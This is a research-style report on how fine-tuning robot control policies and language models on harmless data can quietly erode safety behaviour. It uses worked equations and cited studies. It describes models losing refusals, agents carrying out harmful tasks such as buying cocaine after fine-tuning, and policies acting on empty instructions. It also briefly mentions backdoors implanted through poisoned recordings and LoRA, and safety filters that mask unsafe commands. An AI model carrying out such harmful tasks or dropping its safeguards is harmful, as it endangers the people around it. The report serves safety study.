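# Silent policy drift: whether a robot's safety behaviour survives fine-tuning on user data

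## What is silent policy drift in a robot?

Silent policy drift happens when further training changes how safely a robot's control model behaves, without raising an alarm or changing the robot's separate safety devices. It can happen whenever someone trains the model further on recordings of ordinary work, which several current robot models allow.

In an invented example, a family owns a robot with two arms on a wheeled base. The manufacturer trained it to slow down near people, so its arms move at about 0.3 metres per second beside a child, although the speed limiter would permit 1.0. To teach it to clear the dinner table, the owner records forty demonstrations by steering the arms through the task by hand. She does this in the evening, while the child is in bed, and moves the arms at about 0.7 metres per second. The robot's software then trains the control model on these recordings. A week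 later the robot clears the table well, but when the child walks up, the arm continues at 0.6 metres per second. The settings page shows the same speed limit, minimum distance and collision filter as before, and the emergency stop still works. The limiter does not trigger because 0.6 is less than 1.0.

### From camera to motor

A robot's cameras and joint sensors measure the room and the robot's own body, and the owner gives an instruction in words. On some robots, a planning model, usually a large language model, splits the instruction into steps such as picking up a plate and carrying it to the sink. The policy is the trained model that turns what the robot senses and any instruction into movement commands. The safety layer sits between the policy and the motors, and consists of the components outside the trained policy that check, limit or stop its commands.

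*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing this layer into two gates. A decision gate screens plans before the robot starts on them, and an action gate adjusts or blocks individual commands before they reach the motors. The gates run at very different speeds. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts checks that reason about meaning at roughly one per second and checks on physical motion at roughly a hundred per second. The fast checks are especially important because many policies output a short sequence of future actions from a single look at the scene. The robot carries out the sequence before it looks again, so if a child arrives halfway through, the policy can't respond until the next look.

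*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes acting from training. New observations can change a robot's next action without changing any of the model's parameters, whereas training uses stored records to change the parameters behind all later decisions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the weights of the learned models (the numbers that training adjusts) from the surrounding code, which includes the code for filters, controllers and switching to a backup. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific set of data. It changes the policy's weights but not the sensors, the speed limit, the filter code, the emergency stop or the motors.

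If the planning model is a separate network, fine-tuning the policy does not change it. In some designs, though, one network both plans and produces the robot's movements. *π0.5* (2025) describes a robot model for work in homes that was trained to do both, choosing the next subtask and producing the movements for it. Training such a model on new movements can also change how it chooses subtasks.

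### Building a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a vision-language model and trained to output robot actions. Li and colleagues describe three components: a visual encoder that turns camera images into numerical features, a language model that combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the robot's commands.

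Developers usually train a VLA in stages. They start with image-text pairs, web text and video captions, which teach the model general knowledge about objects and people. They then train it on a large number of robot demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the developers added action outputs to PaliGemma, an existing vision-language model, and trained it on a broad mixture of tasks. They then adapted it to particular jobs with curated data, a step that *π0* (2024) calls post-training.

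The data used in that last step matters for safety. The π0.5 developers kept only successful episodes below a fixed length, and neither criterion measures how close the arm came to a person. They also mixed in web data to preserve the model's semantic and visual abilities. An owner's forty recordings of a table include no web data unless the training software adds some.

Some developers add a stage of safety training. SafeVLA, a method that Li and colleagues review, rewards the policy for completing tasks and assigns a number, called the cost, to each breach of a safety constraint. Training then seeks the highest reward that keeps the expected cost within a set limit. This is weaker than a ban on breaches because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a limit on expected cost can still permit individual breaches.

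The owner's own training run typically uses behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. The training process minimises a loss that Li and colleagues define as an average over the demonstrations:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t},\, c_i\right)$$

θ stands for the weights, N for the number of demonstrations (forty in the example), T for the number of moments in demonstration i, and c for its instruction. At each moment t, the policy assigns a probability p to the action a that the demonstrator took, given the instruction and h, everything the robot had observed up to then. The loss falls as that probability rises, so if the owner moved the arm at 0.7 metres per second, the policy minimises its loss by making that speed likely. The formula has no term for people, distance or harm,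 so training teaches caution only where the demonstrator was visibly cautious. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that imitation learning in general reproduces the behaviour in the data and does not explicitly enforce safety when the robot runs.

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so most people who adapt a VLA use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W as a correction, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than one per cent. The robot's actions depend on the sum, so safety training stored in W may not survive even though W never changes. In the attack studies that Li and colleagues survey,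 researchers implanted malicious behaviour through LoRA alone, which is good evidence that a small correction can change what a robot does.

### Where safety can sit

A robot's safety behaviour can come from the policy's weights, from a separate model that judges instructions or scenes, and from fixed limits on speed, force and distance.

In the example, the robot slowed beside the child because of its policy's weights. This was factory safety behaviour, meaning the safe conduct the policy itself shows when shipped, such as slowing near people or not carrying out a dangerous request. Developers can get some of this behaviour from the model they start with. Google DeepMind built its robot models on checkpoints (saved versions) of its Gemini language model and, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), they inherit Gemini's safety training. That training mainly covers safe dialogue with people,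 and the paper treats safe movement in a cluttered room as a separate problem. Kim and colleagues object to relying on weights alone because nothing then stops a bad decision from reaching the motors.

Silent drift is also hard to detect by inspecting the policy. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) argues that policies that use one large network to turn camera images into motor commands entangle safety decisions with perception and language, and that current tools cannot formally verify them. Nobody can find the weights that slow the arm near a child and confirm that they are intact. The paper proposes splitting the network into two modules. The first condenses images and the instruction into a small summary, and the second, which is small enough to verify, combines that summary with distance and position readings to choose the action.

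A separate judge is better suited to semantic safety, which means recognising that an action is dangerous because of the objects, people or purpose involved rather than the motion. Putting a soft toy on a shelf and putting it on a hot stove can take nearly the same movement. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated written rules of conduct from real-world data and showed a robot rejecting actions that broke them. Fine-tuning the policy leaves such a judge unchanged only if the two are really separate. Kim and colleagues want a guardrail to share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedure with the model it guards, chiefly so that the two do not make the same mistakes. Separation also matters for fine-tuning because, if a manufacturer saves computing power by using one network both to judge and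 to act, the owner's forty recordings can alter the judge as well.

Fixed limits are the most stable of the three under fine-tuning, but they cover the least. A filter can keep an arm below a set speed or outside a set distance by changing the command as little as possible. It cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context, an example from Kim and colleagues. Manufacturers therefore combine layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes layers ranging from semantic reasoning before the robot acts to physical subsystems for collision avoidance.

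The same cautious behaviour can come from more than one of these places, and which one it comes from determines whether fine-tuning can change it. Kim and colleagues give the example, which they did not test, of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child enters the room. In their design, a monitor outside the policy recognises the hazard and converts it into a region that the arm must stay out of. The action gate then slows the arm and widens the clearance from 0.3 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision, to 1.0 metre. This robot would still keep the 1.0 metre clearance after fine-tuning, as long as the monitor recognised the child and the pan. If the wider clearance came only from the policy's training, and fine-tuning wore it away, the robot would keep a clearance of only 0.3 metres.

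### What counts as silent policy drift

Silent policy drift is a change in the policy's safety behaviour that leaves the safety layer unchanged and raises no alarm. The definition rests on a comparison in which only the policy changes, while the scene, the robot's body and the safety layer stay the same.

The change can stay hidden even when the safety layer reacts to it. Suppose the retrained policy sometimes commands 1.2 metres per second and the limiter cuts this to 1.0. Each cut is an intervention, which means that the safety layer changes or blocks a command from the policy. An observer sees an arm that never exceeds its limit. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy, and they ask that logs record the proposed action separately from the executed one. A policy can also become unsafe while still performing well at its task, so good task results do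 not show that it is still safe.

Other changes produce similar symptoms. A family may move the furniture or bring home a baby, so the robot encounters scenes that its unchanged policy was never trained on. Worn brakes and joints can make the arm stop later than it used to. Putting the old weights back and repeating the scene distinguishes both from drift. Zhou and colleagues note that restoring an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or changed friction. If the arm is still too fast with the old weights, it has some other problem. The old weights must run with the controller settings and filters they were made for, so Gao and colleagues say that a rollback has to restore a compatible configuration, not just the weights.

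An edited safety layer is a different case because somebody has changed a limit, a threshold or the filter code, and comparing the settings will reveal the change. But drift can lead to such an edit. If a retrained robot keeps stopping, its owner may raise the alarm threshold to prevent the stops, which removes the only sign that the policy had changed.

Silent policy drift differs from deliberate data poisoning, which requires an attacker. Li and colleagues describe how a small share of manipulated recordings can implant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular object on the table, while the robot still performs ordinary tasks. In silent policy drift, nobody intends harm, manipulates the recordings or plants a trigger. Their survey also includes an attack called SilentDrift, which adds small, smooth deviations to a robot's planned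 movements and is unrelated to silent policy drift.

Some systems also change without any training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that stored their experience from harmless tasks in a simulated household and consulted it later. Attempts to elicit unsafe behaviour became more successful early on, and none of the models returned to its initial level of safety. This is related to silent policy drift but distinct from it, because the agents' memory changed rather than their weights. It still shows that harmless experience can be enough to make an agent less safe.

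### Lost and absent safety behaviour

A robot that acts unsafely after fine-tuning may have lost a safety behaviour, or it may never have had one. To find out which, testers need to measure the policy's behaviour both before and after the training. They can use a hazard suite, a fixed set of dangerous or near-dangerous scenes on which they run every version of a policy. Suppose the suite has 100 scenes. If the factory policy acts safely in 95 and the fine-tuned policy in 70, the robot has lost safety behaviour through the training. If both versions act safely in 30, the behaviour was missing from the start and the owner's recordings did not cause the problem.

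A third possibility is that a policy avoids a hazard only because it lacks the skill to cause it. A robot that cannot grip a bottle will never mix two cleaning products, however the owner phrases the request. Once it learns to grip bottles, the number of dangerous outcomes goes up, even though the robot had no caution to lose. Testers can detect this by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same movements.

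*HazardArena* (2026) uses such pairs. On a real arm, π0 fine-tuned only on safe tasks completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of their dangerous counterparts. When examples of refusal were added to the training data, the figures were 47.4% and 0.4%. The similar rates without refusal data suggest that the skill carried over to the dangerous tasks with little restraint. But *HazardArena* compares two fine-tuned versions without measuring π0's caution beforehand, so the result is evidence that safety behaviour was absent but cannot show that fine-tuning removed it.

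*SafeAdapt* (2026) starts with a simulated policy that has a perfect safety record on one task, then trains it on a second. Ordinary updates produced strong results on the second task but made the policy less safe on the first. This is a loss of safety in the strict sense because the earlier record was perfect, but the experiment is further from household robots, using small simulated worlds and no human demonstrations. No published experiment appears to have taken a shipped robot with trained-in safety behaviour, fine-tuned it on its user's recordings and measured its safety again.

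It is uncertain how much safety behaviour a given robot has before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report that in SafeAgentBench, a test of language-model agents that plan household tasks, even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. Those agents are planners and not VLAs, but the result is a reason to test a factory policy before assuming it is cautious. Testing also helps identify the right repair, because going back to the old weights recovers only behaviour that the factory policy had. Any other safety behaviour must come from new training or from the safety layer.

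## How can harmless recordings change safety behaviour while the safety layer stays the same?

Fine-tuning adjusts the policy's weights to fit the recordings, and those weights also determine how the robot acts in scenes nobody recorded. Recordings that are harmless in every frame can therefore change how the robot acts beside a child.

### A loss without a safety term

The behaviour-cloning loss in the previous section has no term for safety. The consequences are easiest to follow in a simpler version, which squares the difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's:

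$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat{a}_w(x_j) - a_j\right)^2$$

Here w stands for the weights, n for the number of recorded moments, x for what the robot observed at moment j (including the instruction), a for the demonstrator's action and â for the action that the policy would take. Training lowers L by moving the weights in small steps against its gradient:

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat{a}_w(x_j) - a_j\right)\nabla\hat{a}_w(x_j)$$

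Each term in this sum comes from one recorded moment. A scene that is missing from the recordings adds no term, so the robot's behaviour there can get worse while the loss keeps falling. Only the starting weights preserve that behaviour, and training changes them.

More elaborate losses have the same gap. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds two errors together for π0.5, one for actions written as discrete symbols and one for continuous movements. Both compare the policy's output with the recorded action. *Continuous Vision-Language-Action Co-Learning with Semantic-Physical Alignment for Behavioral Cloning* (2025) adds a penalty for abrupt jumps between actions, but a smooth movement can still pass too close to someone's face. SafeVLA's constrained training does include a safety term, but that term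 has no effect on a later training run that leaves it out.

### How ordinary recordings alter caution

Task behaviour and safety behaviour share weights. In a single-network policy, the layers that locate a plate also locate a hand, and the same layers set the speed of a reach whether or not somebody is near. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) states that an update disturbs earlier behaviour least when its direction in weight space is at right angles to every direction that would change the old outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce this condition. In language models, according to *SafeTune* (2026), safety training is concentrated in a few directions that broad task updates overwrite.

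Some of the loss can happen before the robot ships. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, argue that turning a vision-language model into a robot policy can overwrite the general knowledge it needs to reason about risks. They expect LoRA to prevent this only if the robot data resemble what the model already represents. Developers can also freeze the vision-language model and train only a small action module, but *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) argues that this limits how well the model adapts to controlling a robot.

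Fine-tuning can also make a policy follow its instructions less closely. Each recording pairs many images with a single instruction, and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that this encourages a policy to predict actions from the images and ignore the words. Garg and colleagues observed this kind of failure on a real robot. After fine-tuning on pick-up demonstrations, it took a green cube when the instruction named a purple one. A policy that ignores the instruction cannot recognise a dangerous request from its wording and decline it.

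Good recording practice keeps people out of the data. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025), a guide for people who record robot data at home or at school, advises that only the robot's arm and the objects it handles should move in the picture, and that no human limbs or bodies should appear. This makes the task easier to learn, but it excludes every example of an arm slowing down for a person. Even when the demonstrator reacts to someone, the cameras may not record why. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) warns that operators rely on cues that can be absent from the policy's observations. If an owner slows the arm because she hears a child behind the robot, the recording shows only the arm slowing down in an empty kitchen.

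To teach avoidance, a recording has to show the hazard changing what the demonstrator does, not just the hazard itself. In the *Intervention-Robust VLA* experiments, obstacles stood on the table during the ordinary demonstrations but never blocked the arm's path. Two models trained on these demonstrations collided in every test episode in which an obstacle blocked the path.

Owners may also demonstrate tasks faster, or closer to people, than the factory policy would move. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) notes that policies learn the operator's pace along with the task. That pace depends on the equipment. People move a handheld gripper faster than they steer a robot remotely, sometimes faster than the robot's limits allow. An owner who demonstrates clearing a table around her own hands knows where they are and has little reason to go slowly. The policy learns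 to copy her speed and the ten-centimetre gap between the gripper and her elbow. A tutorial from the chip designer Arm, *Prepare the recording workspace*, tells users to review their recordings and reject unsafe motion. That should catch a violent swing, but motion at 0.8 metres per second beside a consenting adult may look normal.

Most data sets contain no examples of stopping or declining. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that a demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some software also deletes the steps in which the robot stands still. They gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

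Data cleaning can make this worse. For a robotics competition, *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) kept only successful demonstrations and shortened pauses judged unnecessary. In a home, the owner may have paused to let a toddler pass, and abandoning an attempt may have been the right decision.

Training on permitted tasks does not fill this gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let a simulated robot begin a prohibited task, then handed control to a policy that had been further trained only on permitted tasks. That policy finished the prohibited task in 99.7% of episodes in one group of tasks and 100% in another. The original policy had also finished it every time, so the safety behaviour was already missing before the further training.

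Small changes can add up over repeated training. An owner might record a new task every month and fine-tune the robot each time from the weights the previous run produced. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that one language model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after three successive fine-tunings on medicine, law and code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes such losses in language models to cumulative movement of the weights, with some harmless examples contributing more than others. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that more passes through the data also reduced safety while task accuracy kept rising, though the decline was less severe for maths and code than for harmful data. An owner who judges the robot by its task results would therefore have a reason to keep training.

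### A worked example with two weights

A policy with only two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it chooses nothing but the arm's speed, in metres per second:

$$\text{speed} = w_0 + w_1 h$$

The input h is 1 if a person is near and 0 otherwise. The factory policy has w₀ = 0.8 and w₁ = −0.6, so the arm moves at 0.8 when alone and at 0.2 near a person. The safety layer caps the speed near people at 0.5. (These numbers are separate from those of the family robot in the previous section.)

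Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyse models of this kind. When many combinations of weights fit the new data perfectly, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the combination nearest to the starting weights. If all recordings show the same input x = (1, h) and the same speed a, the result is:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{a - x\cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x$$

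The numerator is the policy's error on the recordings. Training corrects this error by changing each weight in proportion to its input, so a weight whose input is zero does not change.

In case A, the owner records the task in an empty room at 1.0 metres per second. The input is (1, 0) and the policy's speed is 0.8, so the error is 0.2. Training adds all of this error to w₀, which becomes 1.0, and leaves w₁, the weight that represents caution, at −0.6. Near a person, the policy now commands 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 metres per second, twice its previous speed, although no recording contained a person. The safety layer does not intervene because 0.4 is below the cap.

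In **Case B**, the owner stands beside the arm and demonstrates at 0.8 metres per second. For the input (1, 1), the factory policy commands 0.2, so the error is 0.6. The squared length of the input is 2, so each weight rises by 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, to w₀ = 1.1 and w₁ = −0.3. The policy now commands 0.8 near a person, and the cap cuts this to 0.5. Its speed in an empty room has also risen, from 0.8 to 1.1, although the owner recorded nothing there.

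| | w₀ | w₁ | Command when alone | Command near a person | Actual speed near a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory policy | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Case A | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Case B | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In Case A, the recordings are compatible with the factory policy's low speed near people. The weights w₀ = 1.0 and w₁ = −0.8 would give the new speed when the robot is alone and the old speed of 0.2 near a person. Training reached a different solution because it was closer to the starting weights. In Case B, the recordings and the factory policy give different speeds for the same scene, so no pair of weights can match both.

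### Drift below and above the limit

In Case A, the drift stays below the limit. The policy has become less cautious, but the safety layer permits every command, so there are no interventions to log. The added danger can still be considerable. Doubling an arm's speed quadruples its kinetic energy and, at constant braking force, its stopping distance.

The gap between the factory behaviour and the limit determines how far a policy can drift in this way. In the example the gap is 0.3 metres per second, from 0.2 to 0.5. A lower limit would expose drift sooner but also interrupt more harmless movements.

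Many small updates can use up this gap without any one of them standing out. Suppose that in each session the owner demonstrates in an empty room, 0.1 metres per second faster than the robot currently moves there. The speed near people then rises from 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second over three sessions, and the fourth takes it past the cap, to 0.6. A tester who compares each version with the one before will find a difference of 0.1 every time, but comparing the third version with the factory policy would show that the speed has more than doubled.

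In Case B, the policy drifts above the limit. It commands a forbidden speed on every approach, but the safety layer cuts this to 0.5 metres per second, which hides the drift. The reduced speed is still 2.5 times the factory speed.

The cap also hides the loss of a backup. If the safety layer's sensor misses a person whom the policy's cameras detect, the factory policy still slows to 0.2, but the policy from Case B moves at 0.8 and nothing slows it down.

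*Intervention-Robust VLA* shows the same masking on a real arm. The policies that had hit an obstacle in every episode had no collisions once a filter corrected their movements towards obstacles. Task success rates did not reliably reveal the problem. When the task was to put a sponge in a basket, π0.5's success rate fell from 30% to 5% with the filter on, but NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 improved from 35% to 40%. Because the experiment compares the same fine-tuned policies with and without the filter, it shows that a filter can conceal unsafe commands, but not that fine-tuning had made the policies less safe.

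### What the example leaves out

The two-weight policy receives the person signal h without error, whereas a VLA must infer from images that a person is near. Fine-tuning can weaken that recognition. If the signal fell from 1 to 0.5 while both weights kept their factory values, the arm would move at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 beside a person. Many policies also learn a range of possible actions instead of a single value. If such a policy were trained on equal numbers of recordings at 0.2 and 0.8, it might sometimes move at 0.2 and sometimes at 0.8, while the two-weight policy would settle on the average, 0.5.

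Large networks have far more weights than the two-weight example, which can reduce forgetting. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) finds that, in a simplified linear model, forgetting eases once there are many more weights than the data require. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies conditions in which training a neural network with ordinary gradient descent causes arbitrarily little forgetting. Neither result guarantees that a VLA fine-tuned on household recordings meets the conditions. The two-weight example shows how drift can arise, but it does not predict how large the drift will be in a real robot.

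Regularisation, meaning extra terms or settings that restrain the weights, can reduce drift or increase it. A penalty on the distance from the factory weights reduces it. With a penalty as strong as the loss itself, w₀ in Case A rises only to 0.9 and the speed near people only to 0.3, but the robot also learns only half of the increase in pace. Elastic weight consolidation is a more selective version that protects the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every trained weight towards zero. The recordings in Case A keep pulling w₀ back towards 1.0, but nothing in them restores w₁. If weight decay halved w₁ to −0.3, the policy would command about 0.7 near a person. With LoRA, weight decay shrinks the added correction, which moves the policy back towards its factory behaviour.

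### When drift is small or makes the robot safer

Drift is small when the recordings agree with what the policy already does. Demonstrations at 0.8 metres per second in an empty room produce no error, so the weights don't change. Drift is also small when the two behaviours share few weights. If the policy stored one speed for empty rooms and another for rooms with people, Case A would change only the first. For two tasks learned one after the other, Evron and colleagues find that forgetting is worst when their inputs partly overlap, at intermediate angles such as the 45 degrees between (1, 0) and (1, 1).

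Mixing in recordings of cautious behaviour can prevent the drift in Case A. If the training data include the arm moving at 0.2 near a person, the loss reaches zero only at w₀ = 1.0 and w₁ = −0.8, so the arm keeps its new pace when nobody is near and still slows to 0.2 near a person. In Case B, an equal mixture gives a speed of 0.5 near a person because the recordings contradict each other. Owners seldom have such data. Garg and colleagues assume that users receive the model without its original training data, and use recordings of the original policy's behaviour instead. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* adds that collecting, storing and training on general image-text data would make each adaptation much more expensive.

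Slow demonstrations are common, and they make a policy more cautious. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) assumes that slow human operators are the main reason cloned policies are slow. If the owner steers the arm through an empty room at 0.6 metres per second, w₀ falls to 0.6 and the speed near a person falls to zero. Careful demonstrations beside people help more directly. Recordings at 0.1 metres per second near a person change the weights to 0.75 and −0.65, so the robot becomes slower near people and stays almost as fast when alone.

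Explicit examples of holding still can teach a policy to stop, but they need to be balanced with examples of permitted tasks. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of the instructions in a training set with empty or meaningless ones, paired with a command to stay put. The resulting policies never completed a task on such inputs, but only one of the three trained policies reliably kept the arm in place. The policies also still moved when the instruction described something impossible. When Liu and colleagues trained only on holding still, the robot almost never completed the prohibited task, but its success on permitted tasks fell from over 94% to zero.

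## Do language and vision-language models keep their safety training after harmless fine-tuning?

A language or vision-language model fine-tuned on harmless data may lose most of its refusals or keep nearly all of them, depending largely on the training method and the amount of data.

Whether these models keep their safety training matters for robots because the models may plan a robot's steps or judge its instructions. Any caution a VLA inherits from its vision-language model also has to survive further training on robot data.

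Most of the experiments measure refusal, where the model declines a harmful request instead of answering or acting on it. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests before release, which gives researchers a known behaviour to compare before and after fine-tuning.

### The first measurements

In an influential early experiment, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public data sets that people use to make models more helpful. Developers have since replaced both models. Two of the data sets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, adds images, so the researchers attached an image encoder to Llama-2, much as developers do when they turn a language model into a vision-language model. Each model went through the data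 once, and the researchers trained Llama-2 with the officially recommended settings.

The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. The system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) stayed the same before and after training, so it could not have caused any difference in the rate.

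Llama-2's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% on Dolly and from 0% to 18.8% on LLaVA-Instruct. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% on Dolly. These figures count only the most harmful answers, so they leave out cases in which the model tried to help instead of refusing but did it badly.

The damage also varied by type of request. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the weaker categories in both models and with every data set. A tester who tried only a few kinds of request could easily have missed the damage.

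The Alpaca dataset may not be entirely harmless. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a moderation model over a cleaned version of it, and the model flagged 0.6% of the examples. A few doubtful examples may therefore have contributed to the safety losses in experiments that use Alpaca.

### Why the losses vary so much

The training method can matter more than the data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer chat models on Alpaca, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' benchmark.

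| Model and training method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

With LoRA, training on 100 examples did no measurable harm to either model. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, as a control for their main experiments, which used requests deliberately rewritten to weaken refusals. The control model's average harmfulness score on 520 harmful prompts went from 1.01 to 1.00, where 1 is a clear refusal. These results are fairly good news for owners, since most people who adapt a VLA use LoRA. But the protection weakened as the data grew, especially in Llama.

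The runs that changed all the weights also used harsh settings. They made five passes through the data, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.00005, two and a half times the rate in Qi and colleagues' main Llama-2 runs. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. An engineer who saw such a drop would probably discard the model, so the high rates of unsafe answers in these runs are a poor estimate of the rates after careful training.

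Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally worsened the loss of safety, but more passes through Alpaca did not necessarily do so. The researchers suspected that an overtrained model also becomes worse at giving harmful answers, which would make it look safer than it is.

A perfect safety score before fine-tuning does not guarantee safety afterwards either. Guo and colleagues gave Llama an extra round of safety training on 256 examples, which reduced its unsafe answers to 0%. After LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, this version gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of the requests, against 2.4% for the version without the extra round. With a larger extra round of about 10,000 examples, the rate was 11.0%, still higher than with no extra round. In Qwen, the same extra rounds left the rate at 0.1% and 2.5%, so the effect does not occur in every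 model.

Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data helps, but it did not fully preserve safety in the 2023 experiment. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, the rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. Guo and colleagues had more success with safety training after the harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Scores on knowledge tests mostly held up, but these tests don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

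### Training on harmless agent tasks

Household robots carry out tasks, so experiments with agents (models that act through software, such as by clicking links or running code) are more relevant to them than experiments with chat. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on harmless web tasks and, separately, on harmless coding tasks. They also trained two closed models on the coding tasks. They then tested every agent on ordinary tasks and on harmful ones, such as buying cocaine in an online shop.

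| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 20.6% → 54.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
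| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every agent carried out more harmful tasks after training. Part of the increase is probably a gain in skill, as with the robot in the first section that has learned to grip bottles, though the paper treats it as a loss of safety. On the web, GLM refused exactly as often as before and Qwen refused more often, yet both completed more harmful tasks because they had become better at using websites.

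Llama's results on code are harder to explain by an increase in skill. It completed the same share of ordinary tasks before and after training, but the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose by almost 23 percentage points and its refusals nearly disappeared. The two tests use different tasks, so an unchanged score on the ordinary ones does not guarantee that Llama became no better at the harmful ones. Still, this is the clearest sign in the study that training on harmless tasks reduced a model's caution rather than just improving its skill. Gemini's refusal rate also fell steeply, from 19.9% to 3.2%, but its skill rose too.

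Most of these models refused few harmful tasks even before fine-tuning. Only GPT-4o-mini refused more than about a quarter, and it kept nearly all of its refusals afterwards. A model that reliably refuses to describe a crime in a chat may still commit it when given a browser and a task to finish, so a manufacturer should test a planner on tasks as well as questions.

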